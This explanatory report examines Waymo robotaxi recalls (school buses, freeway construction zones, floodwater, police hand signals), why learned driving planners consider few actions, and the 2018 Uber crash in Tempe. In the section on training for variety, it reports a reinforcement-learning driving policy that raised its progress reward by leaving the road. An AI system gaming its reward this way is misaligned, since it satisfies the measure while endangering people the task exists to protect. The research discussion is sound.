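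The first known incident came on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation. On 17 October, media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In October, Waymo's engineers traced the cause of a rise in such incidents. The company decided on a fix on 30 October, installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and decided on a formal recall on 2 December. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

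Local school officials counted more violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and six by public schools in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. These figures are compatible with Waymo's 12, which includes only citations the company traced to this fault. Some of the other violations may not have led to a citation, or may have had a different cause.

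Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company declined and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Violations after the fix

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of the regulator, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

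*NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*, a news story republished by Head Topics, describes a January case in which the car stopped behind the bus and a remote worker then wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, the remote worker failed to recognize that children were there, and changing the order of the car's goals would not have prevented that mistake.

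NHTSA opened a formal query into the recall on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the fix. The total is redacted in the public version of the document. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but has not yet reached a finding.

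The agency's "majority" of incidents after the fix is hard to interpret because the periods before and after it differ greatly in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query opened nearly twelve months after that. If the agency's count covered both periods in full and the monthly number of incidents had not changed, about 85% would fall after the fix. A share of 51% would then mean that the monthly number had dropped by roughly four-fifths, while 90% would mean it had risen by about half. Changes in the fleet and school holidays also complicate the comparison. Without the undisclosed figures, outsiders can't tell whether the fix mostly worked or did nothing.

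The cause of the later incidents matters as much as their number. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for every case in which a car passed a bus that was preparing to load, loading, finishing, or showing its stop arm. This request covers more than the fault in the recall, where a car responds to the bus but then sets off too early. If cars still set off to avoid being in the way, that would show that the new priorities aren't working, whereas a failure to detect the stop arm would point to a fault the remedy may not have addressed.

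According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of progress, but citations are an incomplete measure, since the first incident on Waymo's list did not lead to one. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

### Construction zones on the freeway

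Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In spring 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in less than six weeks.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

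The company writes that the Phoenix cars did not recognize the closure signs. It is less definite about the Bay Area incidents, which it attributes to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or a failure to recognize the construction zone. Only the first explanation involves a wrong objective, in which the car sees the cones but treats something else, perhaps a vehicle braking ahead, as the more serious danger.

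The "and/or" may be accurate, because the two faults can combine. Suppose a car estimates a 30% chance that a lane is closed. The penalty is 20 points for entering a closed lane and 8 points for staying behind the braking vehicle. The expected penalty for entering is 6 points, so the car goes in. If it estimated a 90% chance of closure, the expected penalty would be 18 points and it would stay out. It would also stay out with the 30% estimate if the penalty for entering a closed lane were 40 points, since the expected penalty would then be 12. In this example either change would keep the car out, so it makes little sense to ask which fault was the real one.

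A missing option may have contributed to the cars' behaviour once they were inside the construction zones. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade said his car sped up while lanes were merging, with construction signs and lights around and police in the distance. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. A passenger can't tell whether the car lacked a suitable way to slow down and get out or hadn't registered that it was in a construction zone.

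Waymo's remedy addressed all of these possibilities together. The software, installed between 16 and 29 June, improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, did more to keep them away from planned roadworks, and made more remote assistance available to any that entered them. Making these changes together is a reasonable way to make the cars safer quickly, but it makes the original problem hard to identify, because even a perfect record afterwards would not have shown which change had made the difference.

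### The ban in California

Incidents in closed freeway lanes happened again after freeway service resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, the two counts can't show whether the cars had become better at avoiding closures.

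According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recalls in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, Waymo had already narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November. The three incidents on 9 November still happened, in a construction zone marked with cones, and Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, saying they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes two recent incidents that the DMV cited. Three robotaxis had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried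 to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. The DMV stressed that both incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

The ban stays until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo said the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets, but planned to continue tests with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086 for all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The company attributes the problem to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times'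 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of November 2026 Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

Tiền Phong describes the eight earlier incidents as failures to identify lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. If so, they were recognition failures, and Waymo's June improvement to recognition was not enough. There is no public information on whether the priorities were also still wrong. The traffic break is harder to classify. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Overtaking slow vehicles is normally fine, so a car that mistook the patrol cars for ordinary slow traffic might have tried to pass them even with a good objective, though using the shoulder is harder to excuse. A car that recognized the police but put too much value on progress could have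 done the same.

### Floodwater and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water.

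The car detected the hazard, which rules out the simplest kind of recognition failure, but it may have underestimated the depth. A wrong objective would also explain what happened, especially as the defect concerns only higher-speed roads, where a stopped car risks being hit from behind. The planner may have given that risk too much weight relative to the risk of deep water. Or the car may have had no option to stop for water on such roads, only to slow down. Waymo's filing is consistent with all three explanations.

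The interim remedy doesn't help to choose among them, because it left the car's decisions as they were. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy. Keeping cars out of a situation prevents harm quickly, but a car that gets there anyway may make the same mistake, as happened with closed lanes in the 9 November incidents.

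The hand-signal recall, 26E087, concerns an instruction that the car followed only at first. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the collision behind it, which happened on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo sent out software updates between mid-September and early November, and says this was the only collision linked to the fault.

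Tiền Phong reports that the company concluded the system did not properly keep to an officer's command once something temporarily hid the officer. This suggests a recognition failure, in which the car lost track of an instruction that still applied, but the rule itself may also have been at fault. A rule to wait while an officer is signalling stop would let the car go as soon as it could no longer detect the signal. The rule should require the car to wait until an officer releases it. If the designers used the first version, the car followed the rule and the rule was wrong. The car could have stayed at the line, so a missing option can't explain the collision.

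### What outsiders can't see

Waymo's filings contain more about causes than most people outside the company will learn, but they leave a lot unexplained. For the school-bus, construction and flood recalls, Waymo left the official form's space for describing the cause empty and put what explanation it gave under other headings.

The explanations are also in ordinary language, which can describe very different mechanisms. When Waymo writes that a car "prioritized" one thing over another, it may mean a weight in a score, like the penalties in the examples above, a fixed rule, or a habit that a neural network picked up in training. If it was a learned habit, no single number corresponds to the priority, and the fix may have been new training data. The planner's objective is not public, so outsiders can't check which description is correct.

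They also can't see how the parts of the system interacted. Driving past a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal, so Waymo's onboard checking layer should have rejected the path if it works as the company describes. The layer may have received the same mistaken prediction as the planner, or the school-bus rule may have had an exception for making way, or the rule may not have been among the laws the layer checked. The school-bus filing doesn't mention the layer.

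NHTSA can demand information that the public does not see, and it has asked Waymo for records of individual school-bus incidents. Waymo could distinguish between the possible diagnoses by replaying an incident in simulation and correcting one suspected cause at a time. If Waymo has done this for any of these recalls, the filings do not include the results.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

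Waymo's main answer to its critics is that its cars crash much less than people do. When it announced the school-bus recall, it claimed its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). In June 2026 it claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, over more than 170 million miles (TNW, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*). By November it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes, which would be a 20-fold reduction.

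Waymo made these comparisons itself. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. It also reported that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. A growing fleet can have more accidents in total while having fewer per mile. The analysis supports Waymo's claim to be improving, but it doesn't confirm the 95% figure because it only compares Waymo with its own past.

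Even if that figure is right, it hardly reflects the faults in the recalls. Waymo reported a collision for only one of the five, the hand-signal case, so completely fixing the other four would hardly change its crash rate. Yet a car that passes a school bus or enters a construction zone puts people at risk each time, even if no one is in its path.

The faults also tend to repeat, which human errors usually don't. If one driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read them correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, and seven of them drove into construction lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. An average over 170 million miles doesn't show how such mistakes cluster.

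A fairer test for the school-bus fault would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass a stopped bus, per bus encountered. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on how often human drivers do this, but the company did not include them in its filing.

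## Why do learned drivers consider so few actions?

Waymo's flood filing does not establish whether its cars had the option to stop for deep water on a fast road. Such an option can be missing because learned planners generate a narrow range of paths. The recordings they learn from limit that range, and training often narrows it further. Computing time also limits how many paths they can consider.

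### One recorded action per scene

A recording of someone waiting behind a stopped van doesn't show what would have happened if they had gone round it. A driving system trained to imitate the recording learns only from the action the person took, so it learns nothing about how the alternatives would have turned out.

*VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses from a fixed list of 4,096 paths. For each recorded moment, training finds the path on the list closest to what the human driver did, and labels it 1 and the rest 0. If the driver waited behind a van, going round it safely gets the same label as driving into it. A second training term lowers the probability of paths that hit something or leave the road, but no term raises the probability of a good path that the driver didn't take.

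All-or-nothing labels also ignore how wrong an answer is. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, give the example of a planner that writes its path as numbers in text. If the recorded value is 31.5, training treats 31.4 as no better than 21.4. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, use a softer target, which gives path $T_i$ a share of the credit that depends on its distance from the recorded path $\hat{T}$:

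$$y_i = \frac{e^{-(\hat{T}-T_i)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(\hat{T}-T_j)^2}}$$

Stopping slightly further back from the van now earns some credit, but going round it still earns almost none.

A large dataset of recorded driving includes some drivers who wait behind vans and others who go round them. What an imitator learns from these examples depends on the form of its output.

### The average of two good paths

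The simplest planners output a single path, and training reduces its squared distance from the recorded one. Suppose a branch lies in the middle of a wide road. Half the recorded drivers passed 2 metres to the left of it and half 2 metres to the right. If the planner's path is $x$ metres to the right of the branch, its average error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+2)^2 = x^2 + 4$$

This is smallest at $x = 0$, so the best-trained planner drives straight into the branch, which none of the drivers did.

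Jiang and colleagues avoid this by predicting a probability for each path on their list. To measure the benefit, they replaced this output stage with one that produces a single path. On NAVSIM, the list version scored 90.6 and the single-path version 89.4 in light traffic. With more than ten moving road users nearby, the scores were 87.7 and 85.8. The list version therefore lost 2.9 points between light and dense traffic, not much less than the single-path version's 3.6, although the paper describes the list version as stable across traffic densities. The average gain from using a list is small, but it may be large in a few scenes, since averaging two paths is dangerous only where something blocks the space between them.

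### How several paths become one

A planner with many possible outputs can still end up with one behaviour. Suppose 70% of drivers wait behind vans and 30% go round. A planner that imitates them perfectly predicts those probabilities, but if it always takes the most probable path, as VADv2 does in its simulator tests, it waits every time.

Other planners produce nearly identical paths in the first place, a problem called *mode collapse*. Chen and colleagues sampled eight paths per scene from each of two planners and measured how far apart the paths ended after four seconds. The average distance was 0.20 metres for a planner built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and 0.33 metres for ReCogDrive.

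Chen and colleagues blame two features of training. The all-or-nothing labels encourage overconfidence in the recorded path. Distant points also dominate the training error, because a car's position varies far more four seconds ahead than half a second ahead. The planner therefore learns too little from the first steering movements, where going round a van begins to differ from waiting.

### Why practice doesn't widen a narrow policy

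Reinforcement learning can reward an action that no recorded driver took, so it looks like the obvious remedy. In July 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, surveyed methods that refine a planner after imitation. Most of the reinforcement learning methods they found use a technique called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or a variant of it. For each scene, the policy produces a group of paths and the reward function scores them. Each path then gets an *advantage*,

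$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes paths with a positive advantage more likely.

If all eight paths in a group wait behind the van, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. If the policy goes round the van once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of eight includes such an attempt is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, so more than 99% of groups provide no training signal about going round. If the policy never goes round, a reward for doing so has no effect.

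Groups of nearly identical paths can also distort training. The formula divides by $\sigma$, so rewards of 0.900 and 0.901 can change the policy as much as rewards of 0 and 1, unless designers add a constant to damp the effect. Many methods also penalise the policy for moving away from the original imitator, which protects its basic driving skills but makes a new manoeuvre harder to learn.

A car that acted at random more often would eventually discover something new, but it would endanger people on real streets. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning needs far more experience than anyone could safely collect on those streets. Random commands are also inefficient. If going round a van takes 20 leftward commands in a row, and the car picks left, right or straight at random each time, it succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts.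 Trying whole paths instead of single commands avoids this problem, but it limits the car to the paths its planner can produce.

### Where the candidate paths come from

One method is to draw candidate paths by formula. The planner takes the centre line of the lane, shifts it sideways by several amounts and combines each shift with several speed plans. Five shifts and ten speed plans make 50 candidates. Engineers know exactly what the set contains, but it has no path that reverses or moves further sideways than the largest shift.

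Another method uses a fixed *vocabulary* of paths taken from recorded driving. Jiang and colleagues built the vocabulary for VADv2 by starting with one recorded path and repeatedly adding the path whose end point was furthest from those already chosen. For Hydra-MDP, Li and colleagues sampled 700,000 recorded paths, grouped similar ones and kept the centre of each group. The VADv2 procedure tends to select paths with unusual end points, while most of the entries in Hydra-MDP's vocabulary are common movements because most of the recordings show those.

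| Planner | How the vocabulary is built | Candidates | Length of each path |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADv2 | Recorded paths with widely spaced end points | 4,096 | 3 seconds |
| Hydra-MDP | Centres of groups of recorded paths | 4,096 or 8,192 | 4 seconds |
| SparseDriveV2 | 1,024 routes combined with 256 speed profiles | 262,144 | 4 seconds |

These vocabularies leave out manoeuvres that the recorded drivers never made and small adjustments that fall between two entries. No single entry can cover a manoeuvre longer than three or four seconds, such as a three-point turn, so the planner would have to assemble it from pieces that each look pointless alone. VADv2's procedure compares only end points, so it also treats passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right as the same if both paths finish in the same place.

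Jiang and colleagues note that engineers can add paths to the list. But a path is a real option only if the planner can score it accurately. Their network gives similar scores to similar paths, so its score for a manoeuvre unlike any in the recordings is unreliable.

In Hydra-MDP, Li and colleagues partly address this by simulating every path in the vocabulary in every training scene and training the network to predict the results, including collisions and progress. Going round the van now gets a score even if the recorded driver waited. With the same 8,192 paths, this raised the NAVSIM score from 80.9 for imitation alone to 83.0, and changes to the weights and the progress measure raised it to 86.5. Doubling the vocabulary from 4,096 to 8,192 paths had added only 0.4. Judging the existing options better therefore helped more than adding options, although some of the gain is unsurprising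 because the network trained on the benchmark's own measures.

Diffusion models learn to generate new paths for each scene by starting with noise and removing it in steps until realistic paths remain. DiffusionDrive starts from a set of *anchor* paths with noise added and refines them to fit the scene, so it can produce paths that fall between the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues, who propose a rival planner, object that the limited anchors may constrain the results and that adding more would require more computation. *DistillDrive* (2025) adds that such planners still train towards the single recorded path. A diffusion planner can therefore make fine adjustments to its paths but still leave out an entire type of manoeuvre.

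### How many paths can a planner score?

Sun and colleagues trained Hydra-MDP with vocabularies of different sizes. Increasing the vocabulary from 1,024 to 16,384 paths raised the score on the second version of NAVSIM from 85.02 to 87.35, about half a point per doubling, and the gains had not levelled off. Training memory rose from 9.5 to 38.9 gigabytes, and training with 32,768 paths exceeded the memory of a 48-gigabyte processor.

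The SparseDriveV2 planner works around this limit by storing routes and speed profiles separately. It scores 1,024 routes and 256 speed profiles individually, discards most of them, and combines the rest into at most 400 full paths for a closer comparison. Increasing the number of possible combinations from 65,536 to 262,144 raised the planner's score from 88.7 to 90.1.

The real choice is much narrower than 262,144 options, however, because training makes the first filter favor routes and speeds close to the recorded driver's. The filter may discard an unusual route that is safe only at walking pace before the planner evaluates the route and speed together.

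Planning time is also limited on the road. A car that plans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for everything from reading the cameras to choosing a path. Yang and colleagues report 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1, a large model that reasons in words, which leaves no time for a second batch of candidate paths. They report 2.06 milliseconds for a smaller planner, DriveAnchor, though the two figures may not cover the same steps. Computing time is a serious limit for the largest models, but it can't explain why small planners also consider so few actions.

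### Training for variety

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the range of paths a planner considers at both stages of training. They picked 12,000 difficult scenes from about 103,000, generated alternative paths by adding noise to ReCogDrive, and kept only the paths with good PDM scores. They also rescaled each time step so that near and distant points counted equally. They then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows results for eight paths per scene on scenes from the training set.

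| Stage | Average distance between end points | Closest end point to the human's | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.20 m | 1.05 m | 90.69 |
| With extra paths | 0.38 m | 1.13 m | 90.65 |
| With extra paths and rescaling | 0.80 m | 1.08 m | 91.31 |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 1.42 m | 0.55 m | 91.55 |

The spread grew sevenfold, but the score rose by less than one point. The extra paths alone nearly doubled the spread without improving the driving.

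Variety made a much bigger difference to whether reinforcement learning worked. After the imitation stage, the policy scored 87.6 on the test scenes. When Chen and colleagues then chose practice scenes by difficulty, the score fell to 35.2. The progress component rose to 94.9, but the component for staying on the drivable area fell to 43.7, so the policy had learned to make progress by leaving the road. Choosing scenes at random, or using all of them, led to similar drops in the score.

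Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing scenes in which the policy sometimes did well and sometimes badly. If a share $p$ of its paths succeed, the chance that all eight in a group have the same outcome is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is below 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 92% when $p$ is 0.99. Training on scenes where this chance was low raised the score to 90.1. They say the paths in a group need "reward-relevant diversity", meaning differences that affect the reward.

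Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, reward novelty directly. They use a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera would see if the car followed a given path. Since it trained only on recorded driving, its predictions are less certain for unfamiliar paths. The reward for a path is

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{PDMS} + \lambda b & \text{if PDMS} > \delta \\ \text{PDMS} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

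where $b$ is a bonus between 0 and 1 that grows with the uncertainty, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $\delta$ is a threshold that stops the policy from earning a bonus for novel crashes. The best results came with $\delta$ at 0.9.

The imitator scored 88.50 on NAVSIM. Reinforcement learning with the PDM score alone raised the score to 90.19, and adding the bonus raised it to 90.36, so the bonus contributed about a tenth as much as the ordinary reward. A likely reason is that the policy rarely produced anything unusual for the bonus to reward. About 99% of its paths already scored above 0.6 before this stage began. Sheng and colleagues warn that training on recorded scenes may keep the policy close to the driving it has already learned.

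Other researchers build variety into the training. DIAL, one of the systems in the survey, gives the network a label for the intended manoeuvre and makes sure that each group covers every label. If "go round" were one of the labels, the policy would practise it in every suitable scene. However, someone has to list the manoeuvres in advance.

### More paths or more options?

A planner can produce many different paths without gaining a useful option, meaning one that would be best in some situation. Two cars that drive straight ahead at speeds that differ by 0.35 metres per second end up 1.4 metres apart after four seconds. The final average spread in Chen and colleagues' experiment was no larger than this, so the spread can't show that the planner learned any new manoeuvres.

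Sheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 1,000 scenes of straight driving. When they changed only the speed along the human's path, the new trajectory was on average 5.82 metres from the original, but the world model gave it a novelty bonus of just 0.04. Changing direction moved the path only 2.15 metres and produced a bonus of 0.29. The bonus is better than distance at identifying a different manoeuvre, but it barely reflects changes in speed. Behind the van, the most useful new option might be to cross the centre line very slowly, and the bonus would hardly distinguish that from crossing at normal speed.

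A more practical test is whether the best path in a larger sample is much better than a typical one. When Chen and colleagues took the best of six paths, their planner scored 94.8 on NAVSIM instead of 90.3. The planner could therefore produce better paths than it usually chose, though a car on the road would need a reliable way to identify them. Yang and colleagues suggest diagnosing a planner by drawing larger and larger samples. If the best path soon stops improving, the planner lacks good options, and a better scorer won't help.

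None of these NAVSIM results comes from *closed-loop* driving, in which the car's actions change what it sees next and other road users react. High NAVSIM scores don't guarantee good closed-loop driving. Yang and colleagues list three planners with results on both the first version of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
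|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40.45% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 30.62% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 57.73% |

The planner with the lowest NAVSIM score did best in closed loop, so a wider option set that raises the score by a fraction of a point may not improve driving on the road at all.

SparseDriveV2, which has a very large vocabulary, succeeded on 70.00% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 69.09% for another planner, HiP-AD. It was better at merging (66.25% against 50.00%) but worse at overtaking (75.55% against 84.44%), where extra paths might have been expected to help most. These closed-loop results don't show how much the extra paths contributed, because the two planners differ in many other ways and Sun and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary size on NAVSIM rather than Bench2Drive.

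### Learning without recorded drivers

Self-play, in which a policy learns among copies of itself, does not require recordings of human driving. Crashes in simulation hurt nobody, so the policy can start from random behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so each copy faces harder situations without anyone designing them.

The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). One network drives every simulated car, cyclist and pedestrian. According to *SHRED* (2026), their behaviour varies mainly because the network receives different extra inputs for each road user.

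Some of these inputs describe the reward. In a simple version of this idea, the simulator draws a set of weights $w$ for each driver and uses them in its reward:

$$R_w(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(s,a)$$

Each $r_k$ measures one aspect of driving, such as progress or comfort. The network receives the weights along with the scene, so it learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, w)$ that covers the range of drivers. A copy with a high weight on progress learns to hurry, while one with a high weight on comfort learns to brake early, and each has to respond to the other's driving. After training, engineers can choose the weights.

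*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* cites Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The project behind the paper, which aims to put a car on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, tried the same general approach with different software. Varying the reward weights produced the intended variety of drivers, but they did not drive as well as Gigaflow's. The project also changed the training process, so this is only weak evidence against Gigaflow's result. Gigaflow's variety is also limited, because it trained entirely on synthetic maps and its pedestrians move by the same equations as its cars.

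Self-play has the strongest closed-loop evidence of the methods described here. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a Gigaflow policy to teach a camera-based planner. The planner drives, the Gigaflow policy supplies the action it would have taken in each situation, and the planner trains on those actions. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, this method scored 14.6 points higher than plain imitation and 3.1 points higher than the same method with only one learning car.

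In one scene, the car ahead slows down and stops. The planner trained by self-play slows too, then goes round it. The planner trained by imitation never learned to do this, because its training examples included too few of the moments before such a stop. The paper attributes the 3.1-point gain over a single learning car partly to more varied interactions and partly to more training data, since every car in the simulation supplies some.

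Drivers that learn only from copies of themselves may also adopt habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such drivers can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. If every copy expects oncoming traffic to make room, going round a van works in the simulator but surprises human drivers coming the other way. SPACeR therefore adds a reward for behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. Another method adds an imitation term to the training, but *TerraZero* objects that this ties the policy to the recorded driving again and stops it from freely exploring other behaviour.

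## When does a missing option cause the failure?

A planner may lack a useful move because its training was too narrow. Engineers also deliberately withhold some moves or allow them only under certain conditions. These restrictions played a part in two serious crashes and in a traffic jam during a power cut in San Francisco.

### One second without braking

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs from the car's data how its software classified her.

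| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
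| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | One-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert, plan to slow gradually |

For more than four seconds, the problem was recognising a woman who was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it dropped its record of how the object had moved, so it kept starting afresh with her. It also assumed that unknown objects would stay put and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

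When the software finally located her in the car's path, a rule for emergencies applied. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software held off braking for one second, a step called *action suppression*. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the employee had a chance to take over. The software didn't signal to the employee that the second had begun.

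If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed, but only when that could still prevent the collision. When it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel almost at the moment of the collision, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

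The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the restrictions affected the impact speed. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. But when braking can build up at only 5 m/s³, reaching 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, which is longer than the car had left. Removing the one-second delay while keeping both limits would therefore have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered at least as much as the delay.

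The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation suggests that a car with a better braking option could have saved her even that late. However, Volvo was testing its own product, and its system was meant to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly slower than the car was travelling.

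Better recognition could also have saved her. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A car at 44 mph covers nearly 80 metres in four seconds, and moderate braking at 3 m/s² would stop it in about 65 metres, so it would not have needed an emergency manoeuvre.

### Why Uber held back the brakes

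Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The concern was reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car wrongly detects an imminent collision once every 1,000 miles and meets a real one once every 100,000 miles. About 99% of its emergency stops would then be unnecessary, and any of them could cause the driver behind to hit it. Other vehicles had hit Uber's self-driving test cars from behind 25 times in the year and a half before the crash, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to sudden braking.

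This explains why Uber wanted a check, but not why the car responded so gently afterwards. A hazard that lasted through the one-second check was less likely to be a false alarm, yet the car still would not brake hard unless it could avoid the crash altogether. That rule treated a collision at 20 mph as no better than one at 39 mph. A reward function with a fixed penalty for any collision has the same fault. Uber had also ruled out braking moderately during the check.

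The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been attentive. Uber had designed the system to rely on her to brake when its software withheld braking. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its ineffective oversight of the people in the driver's seat among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake up to the permitted maximum even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

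### The robotaxi that moved again

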